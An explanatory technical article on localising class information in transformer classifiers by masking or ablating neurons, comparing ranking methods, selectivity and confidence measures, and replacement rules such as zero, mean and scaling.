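# Localising classification behaviour across transformer layers by ablation and masking

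## What masking a layer means and how its effect is measured

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It passes a text through a stack of layers, each of which revises the numbers that represent the text, and the numbers from the top layer determine the output. Many transformers are used as classifiers, for example to sort news items by subject or messages by emotion. Layer masking shows which layers such a classifier depends on. A researcher runs the model on labelled texts, runs it again with some of the numbers at one layer set to zero, and records which predictions change and by how much. Repeating this with the same mask at every layer gives a layer profile, which plots the mask's effect against the layer masked.

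Masking is a simple form of ablation, which means replacing part of a model's internal state during a run to see what depends on it. Ablation is an experiment, so it can show more than a correlation. If a number inside the model is high for every sports story, the model still may not use it. But if the model stops recognising sports stories once the number is removed, the prediction depended on it in some way, though how is harder to establish. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reports ablation experiments on several well-known models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, using datasets with between 2 and 14 classes.

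### From text to class probabilities

A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The 12-layer version of GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per token. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token's vector into another's, so the vector for "bank" can reflect a "river" earlier in the sentence. A feed-forward block, often called an MLP, then processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the existing vector instead of overwriting it.

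Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers exchange information only through it. For a single token, let h(ℓ) be the vector after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) what that layer's attention adds, and f(ℓ) what its feed-forward block adds. The rule for a standard layer, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give it, is then

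h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

where the feed-forward block works from the vector that attention has just updated. Unrolling the rule back to the start gives

h(ℓ) = h(0) + a(1) + f(1) + … + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

so the vector after layer 12 of GPT-2 is a sum of 25 terms: the token's original embedding and two contributions from each layer. The formulas leave out layer normalisation, a step that rescales the vector before each block uses it. In BERT the rescaling comes after each addition, and there the tidy sum holds only loosely.

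At the top of the stack, a final linear map turns the vector into one score, or logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If s(k) is the score of answer k, then

p(k) = exp(s(k)) / [exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(n))]

and the model's prediction is the answer with the highest probability. Only the gaps between scores matter here, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability as it was.

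### Three classifiers

BERT is an encoder, so each token can draw on the tokens before and after it. The input starts with a special classification token that stands for no text. Over the layers, that token's vector gathers information about the whole input, and a small output layer then converts the vector into one score per class. DBPedia-14 is a dataset of encyclopaedia entries in 14 categories, so on it BERT divides its probability among 14 answers. Haider and colleagues used versions of BERT that others had already fine-tuned (trained further) on the classification task.

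GPT-2 and Llama are decoders. They predict the next token of a text, and each token can draw only on the ones before it. As *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains for a model of the Llama type, only the last position therefore has access to the entire input, which makes it the natural place to look for the answer. To make GPT-2 a classifier, Haider and colleagues followed each text with a separator token and the class label, and trained the model for three epochs (passes through the data). They added each label to the model's vocabulary as a single new token and computed the training error on the label alone. The trained model answers with a class name, and on DBPedia-14 it gives the correct label an average probability of 99.0 per cent.

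Llama got no extra training. It received a prompt with a few solved examples followed by the new text, and continued the prompt with a label. Its readout covers the whole vocabulary, so words that are not labels also receive some of the probability. That is probably why its confidence starts much lower, at 53.3 per cent on DBPedia-14, even though its accuracy there is 100 per cent.

Llama starts with perfect accuracy because Haider and colleagues kept only texts that it had classified correctly, 2,000 per class. In an ordinary test set, disturbing the model also corrects some wrong answers by chance, which offsets part of the loss in accuracy, but this sample has no wrong answers to correct. The drops in Llama's accuracy are therefore somewhat inflated compared with GPT-2's, by an amount nobody has measured.

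### Where the mask goes

The procedure itself is short. The program computes the output of the chosen layer as usual, sets the selected coordinates of that vector to zero, and passes the altered vector on to the next layer. From there the run continues normally, and the model's weights stay as they were. Haider and colleagues use "neuron" for one coordinate of a layer's output vector, and neuron masking means setting the chosen neurons to zero on every input. (Range masking, a gentler variant, zeroes a neuron only when its value lies in the range typical of the class under study.)

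They apply the mask only to the vector of the token that the label comes from, which is the classification token in BERT and the last token in GPT-2 and Llama. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, do the same in the final layer of two other language models, after the feed-forward block adds its result and immediately before the readout. They restrict the mask to this token to keep effects from earlier tokens out of the measurement.

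What happens next depends on how many layers are left. Suppose the mask changes the vector after layer ℓ by an amount δ. Because everything in the stream adds up, the change in the final vector is

δ + (the resulting changes in a(k) and f(k), summed over all layers k after ℓ)

The first term reaches the readout directly through the stream. The second arises because later layers compute their contributions from the altered vector, which changes what they add. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that when contributions are additive, the output of any component can influence any later one, however many layers lie between them. A mask applied after the last layer affects only the readout, so the second term is zero, whereas a mask applied after layer 3 of 12 can also affect what the nine remaining layers compute.

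Zeroing large coordinates shrinks the vector, so the next normalisation step scales up the remaining coordinates and they reach the next block with different values. The mask also leaves the vectors of the other tokens intact. If it is applied in an early layer, attention heads in later layers can copy information from those tokens back into the masked one.

Every result should therefore be reported with the depth of the mask, but the published descriptions of depth can be ambiguous. Haider and colleagues place their main experiments at "the penultimate layer", but after their sweep of GPT-2 they recommend layer 12 of 12 for targeted interventions, so they seem to count the output layer as the last one.

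### Coordinates, hidden units, heads and layers

Zeroing a coordinate of the residual stream is different from switching off a component of the model, but the two are easy to confuse, partly because "neuron" can refer to either. For example, a coordinate after layer 12 of GPT-2 holds the sum of 25 contributions, and zeroing it deletes all of them, including whatever layer 2 added. The experiment therefore tests what the stream carries at that depth, but gives little indication of which layer computed it.

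Compare a hidden unit of the feed-forward block. The block expands the token's vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to the size of the stream. Barez and colleagues write this as

f = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where σ is the nonlinear function and the W's and b's are learned weights. The hidden units are the entries of σ(W₁h + b₁), and Elhage and colleagues note that there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has coordinates. Zeroing one hidden unit removes that unit's value times one column of W₂. This is a small piece of a single layer's contribution, usually spread over many coordinates of the stream, and everything that earlier layers added stays in place.

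Attention heads can be ablated in the same way. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads of a layer work independently and that their outputs add, so ablating a head means leaving its term out of a(ℓ). To ablate a whole layer, one can leave out both a(ℓ) and f(ℓ), so that h(ℓ) equals h(ℓ−1) and the stream passes the layer unchanged. Zeroing all 768 coordinates after the layer would remove far more, because it would also erase the token's embedding and everything earlier layers had added to it.

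Nothing in the architecture makes the individual coordinates of the stream special. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that interacts with it, and get a model that behaves identically while each coordinate holds something else. Elhage and colleagues describe this as the stream having no privileged basis. The hidden units of the feed-forward block do have one, as Barez and colleagues explain, because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. In the stream, whatever marks a text as being about sport may lie along a direction that spans hundreds of coordinates, and masking half of the coordinates will then remove parts of many such directions. The measurement is still valid, because the predictions did change, but it is risky to read much meaning into any single masked coordinate.

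### The four measures and the ideal result

The researcher picks one target class for the mask to remove. All the other classes in the dataset are auxiliary classes. Accuracy is the share of a class's texts that the model labels correctly. Confidence is the probability that the model gives to a text's correct class, averaged over the texts. The researcher measures both on the target class and on the auxiliary classes, before and after applying the mask. The differences, in percentage points, are the four drops.

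The ideal mask is easy to define. Let M(x) be the original model's prediction for text x, M′(x) the masked model's prediction, and c the target class. Both Haider and colleagues and Fereidouni and colleagues require that

- M′(x) ≠ M(x) whenever M(x) = c
- M′(x) = M(x) in every other case

An ideal mask removes the target class and leaves every other prediction unchanged. This definition uses the model's own predictions rather than the true labels. If the model recognised 94.8 per cent of the target texts before masking, the largest possible drop is therefore 94.8 points. An ideal mask also changes the prediction for any auxiliary texts that the model had mistaken for the target. Some of these may move to the right class, so auxiliary accuracy can rise slightly. For example, BERT's auxiliary accuracy rose by 1.2 points on AG-News, a dataset of news items in four classes, when Haider and colleagues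 masked half the neurons at the penultimate layer. The definition does not consider the model's confidence or specify which label the lost texts should get instead.

To put the two sides into one number, Fereidouni and colleagues subtract the average drop on the auxiliary classes from the drop on the target class:

selectivity = target drop − average auxiliary drop

They compute it once for accuracy and once for confidence. (Anyone who compares the two papers should know that the symbol ΔAcc has different meanings in them. For Fereidouni and colleagues it is this difference. For Haider and colleagues it is the plain change in target accuracy, with a minus sign for a loss.)

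Selectivity is convenient, but on its own it hides how much an intervention damages the classifier overall. Fereidouni and colleagues completely masked 30 per cent of the neurons in the final layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, on a task of distinguishing four parts of speech. Target accuracy fell by 71.0 points and auxiliary accuracy by 59.4, for a selectivity of 11.5. On DBPedia, they weakened all the neurons in the same layer, each in proportion to the probability that its value came from the target class. Target accuracy fell by 12.6 points and auxiliary accuracy by 1.3, for a selectivity of 11.3. The two selectivities are nearly equal, even though the part-of-speech mask severely damaged the classifier and the milder DBPedia intervention had little effect on it.

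Gains on the auxiliary classes can also inflate selectivity. One experiment used an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with a sparse autoencoder, a trained network that rewrites a layer's activations as many features, few of them active at once. Masking the top 10 per cent of those features on a six-class emotion task gave a selectivity of 74.4 points for confidence, but the target's confidence fell by only 32.9 points. The remaining 41.5 points came from a rise in confidence on the auxiliary classes. Selectivity for accuracy was only 9.0 points. Reports should therefore give the target and auxiliary changes as well as the difference between them.

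### Why accuracy needs confidence beside it

BERT on DBPedia-14 shows how far the two measures can come apart. Haider and colleagues masked half of the neurons at the penultimate layer, taking each of the 14 classes in turn as the target. These are the averages:

| BERT, DBPedia-14, penultimate layer, 50% of neurons masked | Before (%) | After (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy | 99.2 | 96.4 | 2.8 |
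| Target confidence | 99.1 | 20.5 | 78.6 |
| Auxiliary accuracy | 99.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |
| Auxiliary confidence | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |

The mask barely changed the model's accuracy, but the drop in confidence suggests that it removed most of the information the model was using. Selectivity is 2.8 points when measured by accuracy and 76.9 points when measured by confidence.

Both can be true because the correct class only needs a higher softmax probability than each of the others. After the mask, it has a probability of about 0.205, which leaves 0.795 for the other 13 classes. If they share that equally, each gets about 0.061, less than a third of the correct class's probability, so the correct class still comes first. With 14 classes, a class can come first with any probability above 1/14, or about 0.071, but it is certain to do so only above one half. In between, the outcome depends on how the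 rest is distributed. If one other class had received 0.3, BERT would have got the text wrong with the same 0.205 on the correct class.

Before the mask, the ratio between the correct class and an average rival was about 0.991 to 0.0007. The logarithm of that ratio gives a score gap of roughly 7.3, which fell to about 1.2 after the mask. The mask removed five sixths of the correct class's lead, but accuracy measures only whether the correct class is ahead.

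The results for single classes show that the loss of confidence was general. A mean confidence of 0.2 could otherwise have come from a few texts at 1 and many at 0. For class 8, mean confidence fell to 19.2 per cent, while accuracy fell only from 100 to 99.9 per cent. Nearly every text therefore still had the correct class in first place, which requires a probability of at least 0.071. Given that minimum and the low mean, no more than about one text in eight can have kept its full confidence.

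The loss in accuracy differed a good deal between classes, though, with class 2 losing 23.9 points and class 8 only 0.1. The published average loss of 2.8 points is a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme classes at either end. The plain mean over all 14 classes is 4.6 points.

The number of classes affects how far confidence can fall before accuracy falls too. With two classes, a model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.2 is always wrong, because the other class has 0.8. On AG-News, which has four classes, the same kind of mask lowered BERT's confidence by 59.0 points, less than on DBPedia-14, but lowered its accuracy by 27.1 points, far more than on DBPedia-14. The news categories may also be harder to tell apart, however.

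A layer profile based on accuracy alone would show almost no effect at this point in BERT, and a reader might conclude that the class information was elsewhere. Average confidence can also miss changes in accuracy. If the model gets a text right by 51 per cent to 49, a shift of little more than one point changes the label but hardly affects the average. The size of a drop in confidence is also limited by the starting value. Llama starts at 53.3 per cent on DBPedia-14, so the drop of 52.8 points after masking 30 per cent of the neurons at the penultimate layer is close to a total loss. The same drop would have left BERT with nearly half of its confidence.

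### Damage outside the task

All four measures are computed on the classification dataset. A mask can damage the language model's other abilities without changing the class labels it predicts, so two further checks are common.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averages these logarithms, reverses the sign and applies the exponential function. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Llama-3.2-3B has a perplexity of 7.007 on Wikipedia text before masking. When Haider and colleagues masked 30 per cent of the neurons in its penultimate layer, with AG-News classes as targets, perplexity rose to 12.757. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct next tokens therefore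 fell from about 14 per cent to about 8 per cent.

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that tests knowledge and reasoning in dozens of school, university and professional subjects. Llama's MMLU score under the same mask fell from 53 to 51.0 per cent.

Perplexity is more sensitive than accuracy on the auxiliary classes and can reveal harm that it misses. In a related experiment on AG-News, Haider and colleagues left the neurons on and added a fixed vector to Llama's residual stream to push it away from class 0. Target accuracy fell by 93.8 points and auxiliary accuracy by only 2.5, which is close to the ideal result. But perplexity rose by 3.8, more than half its starting value, so the model had become markedly worse at predicting ordinary text.

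The MMLU exam is more likely than perplexity to show that a model has lost knowledge. Most tokens in running text are predictable from grammar and the last few words, so a model could forget a fair amount of chemistry before its perplexity changed much. But MMLU is a coarse measure. Llama's score fell by about 21 points when Haider and colleagues deleted one entire direction from the stream at layer 14, but perplexity had risen by more than 900, which already showed that the model was broken. Small changes in the score deserve little weight. The class-by-class MMLU changes that Haider and colleagues list for Llama are all multiples of half a point, which is what a test of 200 questions would produce. If the test was that size, a loss of two points amounts to four questions.

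Neither check suits a BERT classifier, because its output layer produces 14 class scores and no text. The auxiliary classes are therefore the only measure of collateral damage. Confidence on these classes is more informative than accuracy, because BERT's accuracy can hold steady while its confidence falls.

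## Choosing which neurons to mask, and how many

A layer of GPT-2 has 768 coordinates, or neurons, and the size of the drops in performance depends heavily on which ones the mask covers. To choose them, researchers usually run the training texts through the model, store each neuron's value at the chosen layer and group these values by class. A formula then scores every neuron for the target class, and the mask covers the highest-scoring neurons, often the top 20 to 50 per cent.

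### Three ways to rank neurons

Haider and colleagues compared three such formulas. Let h(j, x) be the value of neuron j for text x, and let q(j, c) be the average of h(j, x) over the training texts of class c.

Mean activation is the simplest. It averages the size of a neuron's value over the texts of the class and ignores the sign, because a strongly negative value can also carry information:

m(j, c) = average of |h(j, x)| over all texts x in class c

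A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the layer's values. For each class it computes a weighted sum of the d neurons, plus a constant:

z(c, x) = w(1, c) h(1, x) + … + w(d, c) h(d, x) + b(c)

Training adjusts the probe's weights until the correct class tends to get the highest sum, and the neurons are then ranked by |w(j, c)|. Haider and colleagues added an elastic-net penalty, which penalises both the absolute values and the squares of the weights, to keep training from giving many redundant neurons nearly equal weights.

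The third method, called "probeless", trains no classifier and compares the class averages directly:

r(j) = sum of |q(j, c) − q(j, c′)| over all pairs of classes c and c′

This formula does not include a target class, so taken literally it gives every class the same mask. The experiments must have used a class-specific version, presumably one that keeps only the pairs involving the target. In GPT-2, five of the six emotion classes each lost at least 16.4 points of accuracy when they were the target of a probeless mask, but those five lost only 11.3 points on average when the sixth class was the target. A single shared mask would have caused the same losses in both cases.

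The three formulas can easily rank neurons differently. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the classes are sport and business. Neuron A is 10 for both classes, neuron B is 3 for sport and 1 for business, and neuron C is 0.2 for sport and −0.2 for business. Ranking by mean activation for sport gives A, B, C. Ranking by the difference between class averages gives B, C, A, because A is the same for both classes. Ranking by probe weight may well put C first, because C differs by only 0.4 between the classes and needs five times B's weight to separate the sums by the same amount.

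These methods grew out of earlier work on single neurons. Morcos and colleagues deleted units from image classifiers in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018) and found that a unit's preference for one class was a poor guide to how much the network's performance depended on it. Dalvi and colleagues introduced the ranking by probe weights for language and translation models in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2019). Antverg and Belinkov objected in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2022) that a good probe can make a bad ranking look good and that a neuron can encode a property the model never uses, and they proposed the probeless method. More recent work has mostly kept the rankings but masks ranges of a neuron's values or the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of whole neurons.

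### The rankings compared

Haider and colleagues masked the top 30 per cent of neurons under each ranking on Emotions, a dataset of short messages in six classes. The drops are in percentage points of accuracy:

| Emotions, penultimate layer, 30% of neurons masked | Target drop | Auxiliary drop | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mean activation | 73.5 | 10.3 | 63.2 |
| GPT-2, probeless | 52.4 | 8.6 | 43.8 |
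| GPT-2, probe | 5.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mean activation | 80.5 | 51.1 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, probeless | 75.1 | 75.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, probe | 17.7 | 16.9 | 0.8 |

Mean activation performs best in both models, and Haider and colleagues adopted it for their main experiments. In Llama, though, no ranking isolates the target class well. The probeless mask hurts all classes equally, and the probe's mask spares the auxiliary classes mainly because it has little effect on any class. Llama's results are even weaker when measured by confidence, with a selectivity of 10.1 points for mean activation.

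The probe's results in GPT-2 varied widely between classes, which its average doesn't show. The table reports trimmed means, which exclude the probe's one success, its mask for class 0. That mask lowered target accuracy by 61.3 points and auxiliary accuracy by 1.0, making it slightly more selective than the mean-activation mask for the same class. The probe's mask for class 2 raised target accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered auxiliary accuracy by 34.7. The probeless masks were also erratic, and the one for class 1 raised that class's accuracy by 4.5 points. The mean-activation masks all lowered target accuracy by at least 58.7 points.

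Two inconsistencies in the published figures limit what we can conclude from the table. The main results repeat the GPT-2 figures for mean activation but label them as masking 50 per cent of the neurons. If that label is correct, part of the method's lead may come from masking more neurons. For Llama, the main results give an auxiliary drop of 69.6 points instead of 51.1 for the same dataset, ranking and share of neurons masked, which would cut selectivity to 9.9.

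Mean activation also has an advantage built into the test. Setting a neuron to zero changes it by exactly its own value. If the mask sits directly before the readout, and one ignores normalisation, zeroing neuron j changes the score of class k by

−u(j, k) h(j, x)

where u(j, k) is the readout's weight. Ranking by mean activation selects neurons with large values of h, so the mask is certain to change the vector a great deal. The probe's ranking selects large weights, which often belong to neurons with small values, like neuron C in the example, and zeroing those hardly changes anything. Neither ranking considers the product of weight and value, which determines the effect. A mask that moved neurons to some value other than zero could therefore favour a different ranking.

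The order changed when Haider and colleagues had Llama predict pronouns in ordinary text. They used 400 examples per concept to rank the neurons and 100 to test the mask. Masking the top 20 per cent by mean activation lowered target accuracy by 79 points and auxiliary accuracy by 35, a selectivity of 44 points. Masking the same share by the probeless ranking lowered them by 73 and 24, a selectivity of 49 points. It also raised perplexity by 2.03, compared with 8.94 for mean activation. Haider and colleagues used the probeless ranking for the rest of their experiments on pronouns, punctuation and grammar. Masking by mean activation probably raised perplexity more because it picks neurons that are large on every input, including a few unusually large coordinates that the whole model relies on.

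*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) found that ranking methods had over 60 per cent of their rankings in common, despite their different theoretical bases. It also found the methods most sensitive to the last layer's representations, so the choice of ranking method may matter more near the output than elsewhere.

### The same neurons rank high for several classes

Even the best of these masks in GPT-2 lowers accuracy on the auxiliary classes, because many neurons that matter for one class also matter for others. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, meaning they respond to several distinct concepts.

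On IMDB, a dataset of positive and negative film reviews, Haider and colleagues took the top 30 per cent of GPT-2's neurons by mean activation for each class, about 230 neurons per set. The two sets overlapped by more than 60 per cent. They do not give the formula for overlap, but the figure is well above chance on either common definition. Two random sets of this size would overlap by 30 per cent if overlap means the share of one set that also belongs to the other, and by about 18 per cent if it means intersection over union (the neurons in both sets divided by the neurons in at least one).

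Fereidouni and colleagues used a stricter measure in the final layer of Gemma-2-2B. They took the 80 neurons with the highest mean activation for each class, then divided the number of neurons in every class's set by the number in at least one. The result was about 38 per cent for four parts of speech and about 9 per cent for the 14 classes of DBPedia. Chance cannot explain either figure, because four random sets of 80 neurons from a layer this wide would share fewer than 0.01 neurons on average, and 14 sets would share even fewer.

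The percentages understate how similar the sets are. For an overlap of 38 per cent across four sets, between 31 and 56 of each class's 80 neurons must belong to all four. A high overlap is also harder to reach with more classes, because a neuron counts only if every class's set includes it. The lower figure for DBPedia is therefore weak evidence that its classes use more separate neurons.

Some of this overlap comes from the ranking itself. A neuron like A in the example, with a value of 10 for every class, ranks at the top for every class under mean activation but doesn't help tell the classes apart. Comparing class averages would exclude it. But with only two classes, that method has the worse problem of giving both the same mask, because |q(j, 1) − q(j, 2)| is the same whichever class is the target.

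A neuron that ranks high for every class can still distinguish between them. Haider and colleagues plotted two GPT-2 neurons that were in the top 5 per cent for all four AG-News classes. The values of neuron 480 fell into partly separate ranges for the different classes, while those of neuron 675 overlapped completely. Neuron masking removes a neuron's value on every input, so masking neuron 480 to remove one class also removes its information about the others, even though their values lie in partly different ranges.

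Llama seems to have fewer neurons whose values clearly separate the classes. Haider and colleagues measured how much each neuron's values for one class overlapped with its values for another. On Emotions, the overlap exceeded 75 per cent in 41.7 per cent of Llama's comparisons and 25.9 per cent of GPT-2's. It was below 25 per cent in only 4.4 per cent of Llama's comparisons and 22.0 per cent of GPT-2's. This fits the heavy damage to Llama's auxiliary classes, although the two models also differ in size and training.

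### How the damage grows with the share masked

There is no standard share of neurons to mask. Haider and colleagues mostly masked 50 per cent of the neurons in BERT and GPT-2 but 30 per cent in Llama, and Llama still lost more accuracy on the auxiliary classes. They suggest that fine-tuned classifiers store class information redundantly, so more neurons can be masked before the rest fail to compensate. Fereidouni and colleagues chose a share for each dataset, masking 20 or 30 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and between 10 and 40 per cent in the distilled DeepSeek-R1. Some of the difference in selectivity between two models or datasets may therefore reflect the share of neurons masked.

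For GPT-2 on Emotions, masking the top 20 per cent of neurons at layer 12 lowered target accuracy by 57.1 points and auxiliary accuracy by 6.0, averaged over all six classes. In the experiment labelled 30 per cent at the penultimate layer, which is probably the same depth, the average drops were 73.4 and 12.0. The larger mask therefore lowered target accuracy by a further 16.3 points and auxiliary accuracy by a further 6.0, raising selectivity from 51.1 to 61.4.

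More than four fifths of the auxiliary loss at 20 per cent came from the mask for class 5, which caused a loss of 30.0 points on the other classes. The larger mask for class 5 caused a loss of 30.1 points. The neurons responsible were evidently near the top of the ranking for this class, so a somewhat smaller mask might still have included them.

Enlarging the mask eventually stops helping. Haider and colleagues increased the share of neurons masked in GPT-2 step by step to 100 per cent. Under neuron masking, auxiliary accuracy fell steeply once the mask covered more than about half of the neurons. Range masking did similar damage to the target class, but auxiliary accuracy stayed much steadier up to 100 per cent.

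Part of the explanation is that the masks for different classes, such as sport and business, overlap more as they cover more of a layer. Two random masks that each cover half of a layer have, on average, half of their neurons in common, and two masks that cover the whole layer are identical. If a mask covers every neuron directly before the readout, the readout receives the same vector of zeros for every text and gives every text the same label.

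The neurons added later are also less specific to the target class. For one AG-News class, Haider and colleagues plotted the values of two neurons each from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. The classes were most distinct in the top pair and overlapped most in the bottom pair. Extending the mask down the ranking therefore adds neurons that distinguish the target less and less, while moving the vector further from those that occurred in training.

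For these reasons, it is better to measure the target and auxiliary drops at several shares of neurons than to draw a conclusion from one. The final share should be chosen on texts not used in the final test. Random masks of the same sizes show how much of each drop comes from the number of neurons masked, regardless of which ones. The series should begin with very small masks, because in some models one or two neurons account for about half of a verdict.

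### Masking a few features instead

Sparse autoencoder features are smaller units to remove than the original neurons, and they overlap less between classes. For the four parts of speech, Fereidouni and colleagues found that the overlap of the top 80 fell from about 38 per cent with neurons to about 18 per cent with an autoencoder of roughly 16,000 features, which is still far above chance.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested how much a few features matter in the 12-layer GPT-2. In each prompt, two people go somewhere and one of them gives an object to someone, so the correct next word is the other person's name. The measure is the logit difference, the correct name's score minus the wrong name's score. Munigety trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on the last token's vector at layer 9 (the paper counts layers from 0), and looked for features that were strongly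 active when a particular name was the answer. All 16 names in the prompts had at least one such feature.

Removing one such feature lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average when its own name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Removing 15 together lowered the average over all prompts only from 3.71 to 3.33, equivalent to reducing the odds in favour of the correct name from about 41:1 to about 28:1. The model still preferred the correct name in 98.4 per cent of cases.

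Munigety's conclusion that the model has redundant pathways for the task may be true, but the small combined effect is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The ten most selective features belong to ten different names, so a typical prompt loses at most one feature that concerns its answer. If removing each feature lowers the logit difference by 0.67 on its own name's prompts and has no effect on others, removing all ten should lower the average by 10/16 × 0.67, or about 0.42. The measured drop was 0.39. The single-feature results are stronger evidence of redundancy. The largest of the ten effects that Munigety lists for a feature on its own name's prompts is 1.16, less than a third of the average logit difference, so most of the preference must come from elsewhere.

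Masking a small number of features can also do considerable damage. When Haider and colleagues masked 81 of about 16,000 features in Gemma-2-2B on DBPedia, auxiliary accuracy fell by 16.9 points and perplexity rose by 9.5. The mask covered half a per cent of the features, but an average text activated only 226 of them. For an autoencoder, it is more useful to compare the size of the mask with the number of active features, because masking an inactive feature changes nothing.

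Ranking features is no easier than ranking neurons. For ten features, Munigety compared the effect of removing the feature with the ratio of its mean activation when its name was the answer to its mean activation when the name was the wrong option. The feature for "Sid" had a ratio of about 320, and removing it lowered the logit difference by 0.34. The feature for "Jane" had a ratio of about 19, and removing it lowered the difference by 1.16. Across all ten, the correlation between ratio and effect was −0.56. With so few features, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in eleven, but the result agrees with what Morcos and colleagues found for units in image classifiers.

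## Choosing what replaces the masked activations

After choosing the neurons, a researcher needs a rule for replacing their activations. Most of the experiments described so far used zero, but any other fixed number would also erase the information in a neuron's value. Some newer rules change an activation only when its value is typical of the target class.

An invented neuron makes the rules easier to compare. On texts of the target class, its values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. On texts of a second class, the mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is the same. On a new text, the neuron's value is 2.5. Below, φ(x) is the value a rule substitutes for x.

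### Zero and other constants

The simplest rule is

φ(x) = 0

Setting masked neurons to zero needs no data beyond what the ranking used, and it removes the information they carry about the text. Any other constant, such as 0.5, also removes that information, so the case for or against zero rests on its side effects. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), split the damage from an ablation into two parts: the loss of the neuron's information, which is the same for every constant, and the noise created when the mask moves the model's internal state away from its usual values. This noise grows as the constant gets further from the neuron's normal value.

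*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains why researchers regard zero as an aggressive choice. All components share the residual stream, so zeroing one that is irrelevant to the task can still disturb later ones that are relevant. For the example neuron, zero is five standard deviations below the target class's mean and almost nine below the other class's, so later layers would almost never have received a zero from either class. Zero may also be typical of a third class, in which case the mask makes target texts resemble that class at this neuron.

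A common alternative is the neuron's average m on general text:

φ(x) = m

Haider and colleagues computed m on Wikipedia. If the example neuron averages 0.5 there, masking changes its activation from 2.5 to 0.5. They cite *Self-conditioning pre-trained language models* (2021) as a precedent, but that method does nearly the opposite. It sets neurons to their typical values when a concept is present, to make the model write about that concept. Removing a class requires an average taken from text in which the class is rare.

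The constant can also be a separate mean for each token position or a value found by optimisation, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes. Pochinkov and colleagues proposed using each neuron's most frequent value. They replaced a random half of the attention neurons (entries of the attention heads' output) in Mistral 7B, a language model. Its next-token accuracy, originally 60.1 per cent, fell by 8.8 percentage points with the most frequent value, 10.3 with the mean and 12.0 with zero. In a vision transformer, the three constants did about equally well.

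These differences are small because most attention neurons are centred on zero, so the three constants are nearly equal. The choice probably matters more for a class mask, since ranking by mean activation favours neurons whose values lie far from zero. The mean isn't always less disruptive than zero. When Haider and colleagues replaced whole neurons in Llama, perplexity rose more with the mean than with zero, possibly because an average over running text is an unusual value for the token that predicts a label.

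One can also copy the neuron's value from another input, which is called resampling. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this as probably the most principled option, because the model really produces the replacement values. In the Mistral experiment, resampling was by far the most damaging option, with losses between 33.0 and 42.1 points. But Pochinkov and colleagues took the values from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text, so they may have replaced useful information with misleading information.

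### Scaling a neuron down

A softer rule keeps a fixed fraction of every activation:

φ(x) = αx, with α between 0 and 1

In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) introduced this rule as DAMP while trying to stop language models from producing toxic text. They ranked neurons outside the attention blocks by how well their values separated toxic from harmless sentences. In MPT-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, zeroing a small number of the top neurons reduced toxicity, but zeroing more than 2,000 raised perplexity and began to raise toxicity. Halving the values worked better than zeroing them for up to about 4,000 neurons. They attribute this to scaled neurons still varying with the context, so that later layers still receive part of the signal.

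For the same reason, scaling doesn't remove the class information. With α = 0.5, the two class means in the example become 1.0 and 1.75 and the standard deviation becomes 0.2, so the classes are exactly as separable as before. Scaling only reduces the neuron's weight relative to the others. If the mask covers a whole layer, even that effect disappears, because the next normalisation step scales everything back up.

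Haider and colleagues tried fixed scaling on Llama, but they give the factor as 0.5 in the text and 0.125 in the results caption. The example neuron would be scaled to 1.25 by the first factor and 0.31 by the second, so any replication should test both.

AURA, also from *Whispering Experts*, gives each neuron j its own factor:

α(j) = 1 − 2(AUROC(j) − 0.5) if AUROC(j) > 0.5, and α(j) = 1 otherwise

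AUROC(j) is the probability that the neuron's value is higher on a random target text than on a random text from outside the class. If the value is always higher on target texts, the AUROC is 1 and AURA sets the neuron to zero. If the AUROC is 0.5, chance level, AURA leaves the neuron unchanged. Suau and colleagues estimated the AUROC from 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences, using the neuron's highest value in each sentence. AURA users don't have to choose what share of neurons to scale or a common factor to scale them by. Each factor is fixed, so they can also build it into the model's weights.

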